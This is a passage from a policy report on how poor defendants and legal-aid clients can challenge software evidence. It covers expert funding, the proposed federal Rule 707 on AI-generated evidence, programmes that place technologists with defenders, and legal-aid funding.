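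Volunteers are well suited to early questions, such as whether a laboratory report looks odd and which records to request. A single phone call might prevent a hasty guilty plea. Testifying is a much bigger commitment. The witness has to prepare for weeks, stay available for a trial that may be postponed, and face a hostile cross-examination that academic work doesn't prepare her for. A defender can't rely on testimony from a volunteer who may drop out when term starts.

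Abebe and colleagues suggest that volunteer scientists could write and sign general statements about a program's known problems, which any defence lawyer could file. This would take little of the volunteers' time per case and would help lawyers who don't know where to start. But a general statement can't show what went wrong in a particular case. Unless someone adapts it to the case, it could fail as the copied list of requests did in *Miles*.

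### Shared experts

North Carolina has tried putting experts on contract. Under the North Carolina Office of Indigent Defense Services' *Expert Services Project*, which began in April 2022, public defenders and some private lawyers can consult an expert if the agency approves their request form. They don't have to search for an expert or ask a judge for the money, the prosecutor doesn't find out, and the expert knows who will pay her. The defence also gets some of what Galanter saw as a repeat player's advantage, because the same expert sees evidence from many cases and may notice when a laboratory repeats a mistake.

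The North Carolina Office of Indigent Defense Services says it often connects lawyers with an expert within 24 hours. It reports that in one impairment case, a judge called the expert's report "the deciding factor" in a not-guilty verdict. This is the programme's own account of a success, and it leaves out how often consultations change nothing. The scheme covers drug chemistry, toxicology, pharmacology and digital evidence, but not DNA. Extending it to probabilistic genotyping would require experts in that software who are willing to sign a contract, and there may not be enough for every state to have one.

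A list of names is cheaper still, and North Carolina keeps one. It helps a lawyer who doesn't know whom to call, but it doesn't lower fees or make busy experts available.

### Neutral experts

A judge could instead appoint a neutral expert under Federal Rule of Evidence 706. Both sides see the expert's findings and may question her. Jurors may trust her more than an expert hired by either side, and the public pays for one expert when it might otherwise have paid for two. If her report were already on the public record when prosecutors withdrew the software evidence, the next defendant could still use it.

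Justice William Rehnquist, who dissented in *Ake*, thought a defendant should get only an independent evaluation. The majority wanted an expert who would also help prepare the defence, and this difference matters a great deal for software. A defence expert can privately test a theory, such as that the defendant's brother left the DNA, and if it fails, the lawyer can usually drop it. A neutral expert would tell the prosecutor the result, and has no duty to keep looking for faults after the standard checks find none. For this reason, Abebe and colleagues argue that neutral bodies can improve forensic science in general but are badly placed to do the defence's testing.

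A neutral expert may also be hard to find. The obvious candidates for a case about STRmix have worked for its developers, for laboratories that use it, or for defendants who challenged it. Judges don't always worry about such ties. In one North Carolina case, the defense asked for a psychiatrist's help, and the judge appointed the state psychiatrist who had already found the defendant fit for trial. The state's Supreme Court found no error in the appointment.

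A neutral expert is more useful for a narrow question that both sides are willing to ask openly, such as whether a laboratory has validated its program on samples as small as the one in the case. The answer would be in the laboratory's records, and the defence would reveal little by asking. The defendant still needs his own expert for anything that depends on his account of events.

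## Can the rules of evidence make the deployer prove reliability?

A poor defendant would need an expert less if the prosecution had to prove that its software worked before a jury could hear the result. American evidence law partly requires this. The party that offers a piece of evidence, called the *proponent*, generally has to show that the evidence meets the rules, and in criminal trials the proponent of software evidence is usually the prosecution. This burden is separate from the duty to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

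The burden of proof matters most when nobody knows whether a tool is reliable. Suppose a laboratory has never tested its DNA program on samples with as little DNA as the one in the defendant's case. If the prosecution has to prove the program reliable, the judge should exclude the result. But the jury will hear it if the defence has to prove the program unreliable, because the defence has no tests either.

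### What Rule 702 requires

Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, a party offering expert testimony must show that it will help the jury, rests on enough facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and applies them reliably to the case. The judge must find each of these more likely than not. Rulemakers wrote that standard into the rule in 2023 because many courts had been leaving weaknesses in an expert's method for the jury to weigh.

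An analyst who testifies about a likelihood ratio relies on software to reach her opinion, so Rule 702 applies to the software as well. The rule was little help to Hunter Anderson, because the judges in his case accepted TrueAllele's validation studies and faulted the defence for not testing the program. The burden formally stayed with the prosecution, but in practice a defendant who faces 42 studies needs evidence of his own. The standard is also modest, since a judge who thinks there is a 40% chance that a method is unreliable should still admit the testimony.

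### Output without an expert

A prosecutor may be able to avoid Rule 702 by not calling an expert. Judge Jesse Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, gives the example of a witness who reports a facial recognition result but only "pressed the button" and does not know how the system works. The witness offers no expert opinion, so Rule 702 does not clearly apply. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, writes in an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026) that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the culprit.

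Other rules offer little protection. The proponent has to authenticate the output, but only with enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what the proponent says it is. For some computer records, a written certificate is enough, and it can establish that a printout came from a certain program without showing that the program was right.

The hearsay rule generally stops a witness from repeating what another person said out of court, because the other side can't cross-examine that person. Nobody can cross-examine a program either, but the rule covers only statements by people. Bellin proposes extending it to statements by AI. Judges would still admit some AI output, as they do some hearsay now, and would use the existing hearsay framework to decide which.

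The gap gives lawyers a bad incentive to avoid calling experts. A prosecutor who calls an expert has to prove that the software is reliable, but may not have to if a technician reads out the answer instead.

### The first draft of Rule 707

Furman chairs the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, a group of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to the federal rules. Its members in 2026 included Valerie Caproni, the judge who had ordered New York's laboratory to disclose FST's code. The committee had been studying AI since 2023. It drafted a new Rule 707 rather than amend Rule 702, which had just changed and applies to experts of every kind. In May 2025 it recommended publishing the draft for comment, according to its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025).

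The draft covered "machine-generated evidence" that a party offered without an expert and that would count as expert testimony if a human witness gave it. Such evidence would have to meet the four requirements of Rule 702. Simple scientific instruments were exempt.

Of the 59 written comments received by the February 2026 deadline, three supported the draft as it stood, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) reported that the number of comments had passed 70 by May.

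Many commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. The American Association for Justice, a trial lawyers' group, warned that the rule could catch location data and surveillance footage that courts routinely admit, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Some thought judges should apply standards written for machines. A submission quoted in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026) objected to forcing "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" onto models and algorithms. The committee's reporter, the law professor Daniel Capra, replied that the same output would then face different tests depending on whether an expert presented it.

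Other critics feared that the rule would let parties introduce AI evidence without an expert. Andrea Roth, a Berkeley law professor who had advised on the rule from the beginning, answered that "the status quo already allows this", Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reported. She is right that parties can already do this, and the draft would have made it harder. The critics still have a point, because more lawyers may try it once a rule sets out the steps.

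### Is there a problem to solve?

The Justice Department, which brings federal prosecutions, told the committee in May 2026 that it would rather have no Rule 707. Its representative, Elizabeth Shapiro, said the problem of parties offering AI evidence without an expert had not yet appeared in court. If it did, she said, judges could deal with it under Rule 611, which gives them general control over how parties present evidence.

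Nicole Owens, the federal public defender in Idaho, replied that defenders were already seeing such evidence. She gave the example of Cellebrite, a tool police use to copy the contents of phones. A plain copy may not need an expert, she said, but if someone feeds it into an AI tool that infers who is connected to whom, the tool is doing an analyst's work. Roth added that a judge could now admit that kind of conclusion through an ordinary witness without scrutiny under Rule 702. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association also said the problem already exists, especially in criminal cases.

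Neither side offered a count. The shortage of published rulings is weak support for the Justice Department, because defence lawyers who don't recognise that software produced a conclusion won't object to it, and without an objection there is no ruling. The department's better argument is that the rule could cover too much. Many ordinary tools now combine AI with older technology, so prosecutors could have to prove the reliability of products that nobody seriously doubts.

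Rule 611 is a poor substitute, though, because it lets a judge ask for proof of reliability but doesn't require her to. The defence would first have to explain why this program needs checking.

### The May 2026 redraft

Capra gave the committee three new versions. The first required an expert to satisfy the judge that the output was reliable. The second, which members preferred, ordinarily required an expert but allowed other proof in exceptional circumstances. The third required an expert at the trial too, so that the other side would have someone to cross-examine.

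| | Published draft (2025) | Preferred redraft (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence covered | "Machine-generated" evidence | Products of artificial intelligence |
| Exempt | Simple scientific instruments | Facts a judge may accept without proof, such as distances on Google Maps |
| Reliability standard | Rule 702's requirements | The same requirements, written out in full |
| Expert to prove reliability | Not specifically required | Ordinarily required |
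| Advance notice to the other side | Not in the rule's text | Required |

A draft note for judges goes further than the rule. It suggests asking whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar enough to the case. Tamar Lerer raised the same question about Bode's DNA samples. Judges would also consider what records the system keeps and whether anyone can reproduce its output. A police force that saved only a screenshot of the first eight faces would have trouble satisfying a judge on those points.

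The note would also have courts consider whether independent evaluators and the other side have access to the system, for instance through "meaningfully available research licenses", and whether the other side knows enough about how it works. In *Pickett*, the defence had to fight for access to the source code. Under this note, a prosecutor whose vendor refused access would risk having the evidence excluded, and so would have a reason to press the vendor for disclosure.

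Under the note, judges should in most cases exclude a system's answer if nobody can explain how the system reached it. The proponent can overcome this by offering both expert testimony on how the system was trained and validation studies that show a low error rate.

The redraft has weaknesses for challengers. A note guides judges but doesn't bind them as the text of a rule does. The preferred version would also let a prosecutor satisfy the judge through an expert before trial and then present the output to the jury without one. Roth assumed that the expert might not have to testify even at the first stage, since parties already submit experts' conclusions in sworn statements. The defence could then go through the whole case without questioning anyone who understands the program. The note acknowledges this concern and suggests that judges warn jurors not to trust a result just because a machine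 produced it.

The narrower scope could also exclude older software. The redraft defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. Prosecutors could argue that an older statistical program only calculates and so falls outside the definition. The two most disputed DNA programs, FST and TrueAllele, both predate the current wave of AI.

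### The decision to wait

The changes were large enough that the committee would have to publish the draft again. On 7 May 2026 it chose not to and agreed unanimously to discuss the preferred version with technical experts and practising lawyers in the autumn. A week later, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated that no version could take effect for more than three years.

According to *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026), the committee opened its 15 October meeting in Boston with a panel on deepfakes. The panel included OpenAI and Meta employees, academics, a digital forensics expert and a litigation support specialist from the federal defender system. Rule 707 has not become law, and its prospects look poor. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI project. In an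 abstract posted on the day of the Boston meeting, Bellin treats the published version as dead and says the states haven't agreed on a solution either.

Some defenders are using the draft anyway. Nine days before the Boston meeting, the National Association for Public Defense (NAPD, 2026) offered a conference session on asking a judge for a single reliability hearing "consistent with the proposed Rule 707". Judges can already hold such a hearing, because Rule 104(a) has them decide whether evidence is admissible. A lawyer can therefore ask the judge to work through the committee's list of questions, though the judge is free to decline.

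The committee did approve a change to Rule 104(a) for public comment. The rule would state that the proponent must prove the facts on which admissibility depends by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely true than not), unless another rule sets a different standard. This wouldn't close the gap, because it sets only how strongly a proponent must prove what the rules require, and it is not clear that any rule requires proof of reliability when no expert testifies.

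### What stricter rules cost poor litigants

Proskauer also reports the objection that Rule 707 would force parties to hire expensive technical experts. The rule would bind every proponent, including a defendant. Steptoe's *AI in the Courtroom* describes a hypothetical fraud trial in which the defence offers an AI-produced accounting report to show that the government's theory doesn't fit the data. Under the redraft, the defendant would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced that report. If the court paid for the expert, the federal limit on experts' fees would apply.

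The cost would also fall unevenly, because a vendor can reuse its validation studies, but a defendant with an accounting report has to start from nothing.

But in criminal trials the prosecution offers most of the software evidence, and the defence usually wants to keep it out. A rule that makes the proponent pay to prove reliability would therefore save poor defendants more than it cost them. At present a defendant may have to pay an expert to show that the output is doubtful. Under Rule 707 he could argue that the prosecution had not met its burden, and a lawyer who can read a validation study might do so without an expert.

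The objection is much stronger in civil cases, where a poor litigant usually has no right to a publicly funded expert. A tenant might use a cheap AI tool to find a pattern in thousands of repair records because she can't afford an analyst. If the judge then required an expert to vouch for the tool, she would lose the evidence and the savings. The exception for other proof might help her if independent researchers had published good tests of the tool, but the draft limits it to exceptional circumstances.

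Roth suggested adjusting the rule to excuse late notice for good cause, since a defendant may not know before trial that he will need an expert. Rulemakers could go further and apply the rule only to prosecutors, but that might be hard to get through the committee. When it discussed deepfakes, one member objected to a draft because it would treat prosecution and defence differently.

### Software the rule would not reach

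Even a strong Rule 707 would miss much of the software that challengers dispute. It would apply only to evidence that a party offers in court, so it would not cover a face search that police use only as a lead, as in *Arteaga*. Disclosure orders deal with that problem better.

The federal rules also do not bind state courts, which hear most criminal cases, though many states use them as a model. Hearings on benefit cuts generally follow looser rules of evidence, so an agency can use a formula to determine someone's care without having to show that it meets a standard like Rule 702's.

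### Making the challenger go first

The committee's other AI draft, Rule 901(c), covers deepfakes, which are recordings or other items fabricated with generative AI. It would instead put the first burden on the challenger, who would have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that the item is a deepfake. The proponent would have to persuade the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic only after the challenger had met that burden.

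The difference makes sense because almost any recording could in theory be fake, and a bare accusation would otherwise force the other side to hire an expert. Also, only 15 of the 931 federal judges who answered a survey had encountered such a dispute.

Shapiro identified the weakness of this design when she asked how anyone could make the first showing if deepfakes are undetectable. Capra answered that other signs might be enough, such as where the item was found. Brinsa reports that he has since proposed a list of such signs, including missing metadata, the absence of the original file and gaps in the record of who handled it. But the party offering the recording may be the one holding its original file and history, so the challenger might need disclosure before she could raise a proper doubt.

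England has applied a similar order of proof to computer evidence in general. Until Parliament repealed the requirement in 1999, English prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. After the repeal, courts presumed that it had been, unless there was evidence to the contrary. The presumption spares parties from having to prove that a till or a telephone exchange works, but it also requires a defendant to find some sign of a fault before the prosecution has to prove anything about the system.

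The Post Office's accounting system, Horizon, shows how much harm this can cause. The Post Office prosecuted hundreds of people who ran its branches, based on shortfalls in Horizon's figures. Branch managers could see only that the totals were wrong, and the evidence of faults was mainly in records that the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, controlled. In 2019 a High Court judge found that bugs in the system could create false shortfalls, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law that quashed hundreds of convictions.

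## Do programmes that place technologists with challengers work?

Whichever side has the burden of proof, a challenger's lawyer needs someone to tell her what a validation study leaves out or which records to demand. An expert witness usually does this for one case. A technologist who works beside lawyers every day can do it for many, and may notice that software played a part in cases where nobody had thought of hiring an expert. Several organisations have tried to place technologists in this role. Some have had good results in particular cases, but most publish counts of people placed or trained and little about what happened to clients.

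### Where the idea came from

Muñoz, Graubard and colleagues (2018), in *Public Interest Technology*, trace the idea to the 1970s, when the civil rights and anti-poverty movements gave rise to public interest law, which let law graduates make a full-time career of serving the public. In the 2010s, foundations set out to create the same kind of career for people with technical skills. They called the field *public-interest technology*, though few of the people already doing such work used the name.

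New America, a think tank in Washington, DC, ran one of the early programmes. Its first 16 fellows carried out 13 projects in eight places. One fellow helped Rhode Island redesign its process for approving foster parents, which nearly doubled the number of eligible families in a weekend. New America also began building a network of universities to define the field and train people for it.

Most of these projects helped governments and nonprofits run their services better, whereas public interest lawyers often sue governments. A technologist who finds a fault in a benefit formula also needs a lawyer to file a claim over it.

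### Fellowships

A fellowship pays a technologist to work at a host organisation for a fixed period. Media Democracy Fund's *Public Interest Technology Fellowships* describes a scheme the US grant-maker has run with the Ford Foundation since 2015. A grant covers part of the cost of a full-time post lasting at least 12 months, and the host pays the rest. One fellow analysed the risk scores that courts use before trial.

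The fund lists 57 host places over six rounds, the last in 2021–22. The hosts include civil liberties groups, digital rights campaigns and libraries on several continents, but no public defender or legal aid office. Having to pay part of the salary may have deterred such offices. The fund hoped some posts would become permanent, but doesn't report how many did. Three organisations hosted in three different rounds, which could mean they valued the help or couldn't afford to keep anyone.

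The fund also placed two or three University of Florida graduate students with Washington policy groups each summer from 2017 to 2020. A summer is long enough to analyse a system but not to follow a lawsuit.

NACDL, the defence lawyers' association, planned a fellowship specifically for public defenders. According to its *Request for Proposal for Tech Fellowship Project Consultant* (2022), fellows would advise on cases, research the technology that local police used, and write training material that other offices could reuse. NACDL wanted at least eight to ten host offices. It ruled out offices that already had a technologist or a well-staffed forensics unit. It also ruled out overstretched offices, because they might use the fellow for computer support or ordinary investigations. This second rule was sensible, but it excluded some of the offices with the greatest need.

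NACDL hired a manager to build the programme. The job notice, *Fellowship Manager, Fourth Amendment Center*, allowed six to nine months for setting up recruitment, selecting fellows and other tasks. In April 2026, more than four years after the original plan, an NACDL staff biography still said that the programme "will place technologists in Public Defenders offices around the country". The biography may be out of date, but NACDL's annual reports for 2024 and 2025 mention fellowships only for law students, so NACDL had apparently not placed any technologists.

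NACDL has trained lawyers instead. In 2024 it gave in-depth technology training at five defender offices, trained 2,678 defenders in all and answered 83 requests for help with cases. NACDL's *Building a Community of Justice* reports that a second round in 2025 served five offices and more than 300 lawyers, and that there were 90 requests for help from 26 states. These figures measure activity, and neither report gives the number of requests that changed a case's outcome. Training probably helps lawyers recognise software evidence, but it doesn't give them someone to examine the files.

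NACDL reports one important legal result, a 2024 decision in which a federal appeals court declared *geofence warrants* unconstitutional. Police use these warrants to find out whose phones were near a crime scene. NACDL credits the decision to its lawyers' work. The ruling shows what lawyers who specialise in technology can achieve, but it rested on constitutional law and is weak evidence about whether placing engineers in defender offices would help.

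Fellowships also tend to be shorter than lawsuits. The ACLU's case against Idaho's benefit formula took four years to reach its main ruling. A technologist who began a 12-month fellowship when the case started would have left three years before that ruling, and the lawyers would have had to explain the spreadsheet to someone new.

### Advising lawmakers

TechCongress, which places technologists with members and committees of the US Congress, is the only one of these programmes that reports how many fellows stayed. TechCongress (2025) reports placing 14 fellows that year and 123 since it began. Thirty of the 123, about one in four, became full-time congressional staff.

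TechCongress fellows do different work from technologists in a defender's office. They help to write bills and organise hearings, and they have built a tool for submitting bills electronically. A fellow can advise a senator on AI in general terms and consult both companies and their critics. A technologist in a defender's office has to examine the evidence against one client, keep what she learns confidential and finish before the trial. Advice on legislation can't establish whether the DNA result in that client's case is wrong, though a good law could help far more defendants than she can, for instance by stopping vendors from withholding source code as a trade secret.

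The Judicial Innovation Fellowship places technologists and designers in courts for 11 months to improve the courts' websites and other public services. One of the three pilot fellows worked on tools for people without lawyers in Utah, according to Georgetown Law's *Reflecting on the Judicial Innovation Fellowship’s Pilot Program*. Such tools may make it easier for people to dispute a decision, but they don't give them anyone to examine the software behind it.

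### A permanent unit in New York

The Legal Aid Society, New York City's largest public defender, set up its own Digital Forensics Unit in 2013. Its analysts extract data from phones, computers and social media accounts, interpret phone location records, and enhance video for the Society's criminal, juvenile and civil lawyers. The unit's own lawyers also oppose police surveillance such as facial recognition.

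The unit began with $100,000 of equipment. NYN Media's *How The Legal Aid Society bridges the technology gap*, which summarises a New York Times report, compares this with the $10 million that Manhattan's district attorney spent on a laboratory in 2016. In one assault case, a client gave the unit his phone, which placed him five miles from the scene, and the case ended before trial. The unit could do this quickly because the evidence belonged to the client. It would have been much harder for the unit to analyse a vendor's program that it had no right to inspect.

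Salaries cost far more than equipment. The Legal Aid Society's *Staff Attorney, Digital Forensics Unit* (2025) offered lawyers between $88,568 and $147,907 a year. Even at the bottom of that range, the seven staff attorneys the unit had by 2026 would cost about $620,000 a year before benefits. The unit had five analysts and four staff attorneys in March 2025, and a later notice from the Society lists four analysts and seven staff attorneys. The Society may have had trouble filling an analyst's post, or found that it needed more lawyers who could use the analysts' findings.

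A permanent unit can keep its records and methods when somebody leaves. Its analysts also see many cases, so they may recognise police tools that would be new to lawyers elsewhere. But few offices are big enough to keep such a team busy, and many can't afford enough investigators or paralegals. When the Times reported on the unit, it found no other defender organisation with a comparable laboratory. New Jersey's public defender has since shown that a statewide office can do this kind of work, through its forensic science unit led by Tamar Lerer.

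The Legal Aid Society describes the unit's services in detail but doesn't say how many cases the unit has changed. The dismissed assault charge shows that the unit's work can be decisive, but one success chosen for a newspaper article can't show how often this happens.

### Shared support centres

A shared centre spreads the cost of expertise over many offices. North Carolina's Office of Indigent Defense Services employs a lawyer as Forensic Resource Counsel, whom other defence lawyers can consult in confidence about scientific evidence. The office also runs a website covering 21 forensic topics, including DNA and digital evidence. It has past motions, laboratory procedures and advice on getting a judge to fund an expert.

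This costs much less than putting an analyst in every office, and it reaches lawyers in small towns. But the agency describes its own administrative staff as "remarkably lean", and a lawyer who gives advice over the phone can't run DNA software or spend a month on a case. The service is most useful for finding out whether a problem deserves an expert. The agency can then supply one through its Expert Services Project if the project covers the subject.

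The Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub does something similar for benefit cases across the country. Upturn, a nonprofit that studies technology and justice, built the website with Legal Aid of Arkansas and the National Health Law Program. The site draws on cases in which technologists had already helped lawyers. According to Upturn's *Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub*, the founders wanted lawyers to act before a new system had harmed people.

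One of those cases shows what a technologist can add. Supplemental Security Income, a federal benefit for elderly and disabled people with little money, has a limit on savings. When the first of the month fell on a weekend or holiday, the Social Security Administration paid people early. Its computer system then counted the early payment as savings, which pushed thousands of people over the limit and ended their benefits.

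New York Legal Assistance Group sued in 2018 and obtained documents describing the system's design. Weil and Rieke's *How an SSI eligibility system wrongfully terminated benefits* explains that Upturn studied these documents and found places where the agency could change the software to stop the wrongful terminations. The lawyers could then demand faster repairs in the settlement, which they reached two years after suing. The lawyers already knew about the error and had the documents, so the technologists can't take credit for the whole result, but they gave the lawyers a way to check what the agency could reasonably fix and how soon.

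Technical knowledge wasn't enough in Missouri, where advocates had access to an algorithm's formula and people who understood it, but no way to make the state listen. Upturn says that the founders of the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub had helped to prevent a bad algorithm from taking effect there. But in 2024 the state introduced a new algorithm for deciding who qualified for home care and published the formula, which the Hub analysed. Local advocates warned the state that people who badly needed care would lose it. One of them told KBIA (2024), a public radio station, that they could only let the change go ahead and consider a class action if enough people ended up in hospitals or nursing homes.

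Research on one state's tool can still help lawyers in another. Upturn's *Calculated Need* compares the algorithms that Nebraska, three other states and Washington, DC, use to decide who qualifies for home care. A local legal aid lawyer would struggle to find time for such a comparison, but any office can use Upturn's.

### TechTonic Justice

Kevin De Liban, who led the Arkansas home-care litigation, started TechTonic Justice in November 2024 to help other legal aid offices do the same kind of work. The organisation trains lawyers, gives technical support in lawsuits and helps communities organise against harmful systems. By spring 2026 it had ten staff and an annual budget of more than $2 million, according to its job notice *Chief of Staff*. It works nationwide, with extra staff time for Arkansas and California.

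TechTonic Justice has joined Nicholas Bessey's lawsuit in Nebraska. The local lawyers know the family and the state's rules, and TechTonic Justice's De Liban has fought such cuts for a decade. Legal Aid of Nebraska's *Nebraskan with Disabilities, Backed by Four Nonprofits, Sues State* (2026) links interRAI and similar tools to major cuts in Arkansas and Washington, DC. A national partner can bring arguments and evidence from those places, which gives a small office some of the advantages of a repeat player. The case is still pending, so we don't yet know whether the partnership works.

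TechTonic Justice depends heavily on a few people. De Liban represented more than 1,800 people in 12 years at Legal Aid of Arkansas, according to the National Consumer Law Center's biography, *Kevin De Liban*. He took much of his experience with him when he left, and his old office has to replace it, though offices elsewhere can benefit from his move. The Hub now lists TechTonic Justice as a partner in place of Legal Aid of Arkansas.

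### University clinics and networks

In a law school clinic, students represent real clients under the supervision of experienced lawyers. Harvard's Cyberlaw Clinic, for example, offers free legal services on technology and social justice. Teaching staff can stay for years and build up expertise, but students leave after a term or two, before many cases end. A clinic can choose cases that suit its teaching, whereas a public defender generally takes whoever the court assigns.

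A legal clinic needs computer scientists or statisticians to provide technical help, and those academics have their own research to do. Universities can more easily train many lawyers at once. For instance, Georgetown's privacy centre and NACDL ran a training event in October 2024 on challenging police technology, and North Carolina's defence agency links to the recordings.

New America's university network aims, over the longer term, to produce more graduates who want this kind of work. That will help challengers only if somebody creates jobs for those graduates.

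### Choosing between the designs

| Design | Whom it suits | Main cost | What happens when someone leaves | Results reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowship | An office testing whether it needs a technologist | A salary for a year or so | The help usually ends | Placements, and retention at TechCongress |
| In-house unit | A large office with a steady flow of similar evidence | Several permanent salaries | Colleagues and records remain | Services, with an occasional case |
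| Shared centre | Small offices that need help now and then | A central team | The centre may lose a specialist many offices rely on | Requests, training and selected cases |
| University clinic | Research, training and selected cases | Teaching staff and academics' time | Students change, but supervisors may stay | Mostly descriptions of the work |

For most challengers, a shared centre looks like the best value, as long as it can pass serious cases to someone with time to examine the software. A large defender office has enough work to justify its own unit. A fellowship makes most sense if the host has already agreed how it will pay for the post afterwards. These judgements are based on costs and working conditions, because no programme has shown that its design produces better results for clients than other designs do.

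A proper evaluation would compare similar cases with and without technical help. A centre with more requests than it can handle could choose at random among equally urgent ones and compare the results. It would have to measure more than acquittals, since good technical advice might lead to a better plea offer, a restored budget or a decision not to waste money on an expert. Lawyers may dislike choosing clients at random, but an overloaded centre already has to turn some clients away.

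### People who can translate

Technologists and lawyers often need different things from the same document. A programmer who reads a system's design may see dozens of flaws, most of which have no legal importance. A lawyer knows which flaws could support a claim but may not recognise them in the document, so someone has to explain each side's questions to the other. In the Social Security case, this meant defining a repair for a flaw in how the system counted savings, so that lawyers could demand it by a certain date.

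Employers now ask for this skill. The Legal Aid Society's *Digital Forensics Analyst, Digital Forensics Unit* (2026) requires analysts to explain evidence to colleagues, write reports for court and testify. In *Technologist (Medicaid and other public benefit systems)* (2025), TechTonic Justice asked applicants for a sample of their work explaining something technical to people without technical training.

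The same notice called for extensive experience of building or overseeing state benefit systems, detailed knowledge of benefit rules, and contacts among state officials and vendors. Few people have all of that, and most who do have probably worked for deployers. Lawyers who have fought AI-related injustices are also scarce. TechTonic Justice's *Staff Attorney (California)* listed such experience as preferred but stated that "relatively few people in the country have this experience".

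An organisation that can't find someone to translate between lawyers and technologists can train a lawyer to do it. The lawyer needs to know how the software turns inputs into a result, which records it leaves behind, and when to call a specialist, but doesn't need to learn programming. Sidney Thaxter, for example, was a trial lawyer who came to lead the digital forensics practice at the Bronx Defenders, a public defence office in New York. *About the Fourth Amendment Center* lists him as now working for NACDL, where defenders across the country can consult him, but the Bronx office lost him.

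### Pay and government cuts

TechTonic Justice offered its technologist $120,000 to $150,000 a year, $20,000 more than it offered its California lawyer at each end of the range. At 40 hours a week, $150,000 comes to about $72 an hour, far below the $550 or more that many commercial forensic experts charge to testify. The real difference is smaller, because consultants have to cover insurance, equipment and weeks without work, but it might still deter a forensic specialist from taking a salaried job with a challenger. Someone who could work at a frontier lab would give up even more pay.

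Paying technologists more than the lawyers they work with can also cause resentment. A small office that raises one salary may have to raise others or cut a post. This is another reason to share a specialist, since each office then pays for only part of her time.

Government cuts affect both the money for these jobs and the people who might fill them. In April 2025 the federal government ended funding for NACDL's death-penalty defence training, which NACDL continued on a much smaller scale. The programme provided more than 800 hours of follow-up support to defence teams in 2024, but in 2025 NACDL reported about 50 hours of training and support in total. The programme doesn't place technologists, but the cut shows how quickly shared help can shrink when it relies on one funder.

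The federal government has also trained public-interest technologists. Several of New America's early leaders and fellows came from federal digital service teams. In March 2025 the Trump administration closed one of these teams, 18F. Such closures may briefly make it easier for nonprofits to hire experienced people, but they also remove jobs where future technologists could have learned how government systems work.

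Meanwhile, demand is growing because a 2025 federal law requires many people on Medicaid to prove they are working and adds more eligibility checks. States have to change their software as a result. TechTonic Justice wanted its technologist to help advocates in many states prepare for this, track people who wrongly lost coverage, and recruit volunteers when the work became too much for one person. She would also have to advise on AI in housing, employment, schools and child welfare.

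## Who pays for challengers, and what do funders choose to support?

Legal Aid of Arkansas, which fought the state's home-care algorithm, had a budget of roughly $2.7 million around 2019, according to Nonprofit Quarterly. About 700,000 people were poor enough to qualify for its help, so it had less than $4 a year for each of them. The fees it requested for the 2016 federal case came to nearly 6% of that budget. An office this small usually needs outside money for a big technical case, and every source of money comes with limits:

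| Source | What it suits | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Federal legal aid grants | Everyday civil cases | No class actions or criminal defence |
| State and county defence budgets | The clients a court assigns | Little money for research that helps other offices |
| Foundation grants | Projects that fit the foundation's aims | The grant ends, often within three years |
| Fee awards | Civil rights suits the challenger wins | The money arrives after the work |
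| Private law firms | Large cases that need many lawyers | The firm can't oppose its own clients |
| Commercial funders | Claims for large damages | The funder takes a share |
| Crowdfunding | Cases that attract public sympathy | Unpredictable sums |

### Government money

The Legal Services Corporation supports 129 organisations with more than 900 offices (Poggio, 2026, *LSC Seeks $2.14B As White House Pushes To Slash Funding*). President Trump signed its $540 million appropriation for 2026 into law on 23 January (Congressional Research Service, 2026). That was only 3.6% less than the year before, although the White House had wanted to abolish the corporation and a House subcommittee had proposed a 46% cut (Legal Services Corporation, *In bipartisan show of support, House passes $540M for legal services*). The similar proposals for 2027 may therefore exaggerate the eventual cut. If the House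 committee's proposal of $268 million passes, it would be the smallest appropriation since 1983 (Poggio, 2026, *LSC Decries House Subcommittee's Proposed Budget Cut*).

Congress had not settled the 2027 figure by the start of December 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own version of the spending bill on 12 November, and the two chambers still had to agree on one. According to Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, a stopgap law funds the government until 11 December, and one senator expected another to follow, lasting until February or March. Stopgap laws normally hold spending at existing levels, so legal aid offices would probably keep receiving money at about the 2026 rate without knowing how much they will get afterward. That uncertainty makes it risky to start a case that may take years, as the Idaho case did.

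Even $540 million is low by past standards. Congress gave the corporation more than $300 million in 1990, which would be over $1.1 billion today, according to the Legal Services Corporation's *LSC FY 2027 Budget Request in Brief*.

Since 1996 Congress has also barred organisations that take this money from bringing class actions, even with funds from other sources. Legal Aid of Arkansas could therefore sue over the state's rulemaking only on behalf of named people. The ACLU of Idaho doesn't take the corporation's money, so it could sue on behalf of everyone affected.

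Public defenders get most of their money from states and counties. This funding comes with fewer rules about legal tactics, but it pays for the defence of particular people. A county board may reasonably ask why its taxpayers should fund a study of DNA software used by laboratories across the country.

### Fee awards

In a federal civil rights suit, a challenger who wins can usually make the government pay for her lawyers. This is how the ACLU's side recovered $400,234 in Idaho. But the lawyers work for years without knowing whether they will be paid, and winning has a narrow legal meaning. In *Lackey v. Stinnie* (2025), Virginia drivers had won a temporary order against a law that suspended their licences, but the state repealed it before a final judgment. The US Supreme Court held that the drivers had not "prevailed" and could not claim fees. An agency that drops a disputed algorithm early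 enough might avoid paying fees in the same way.

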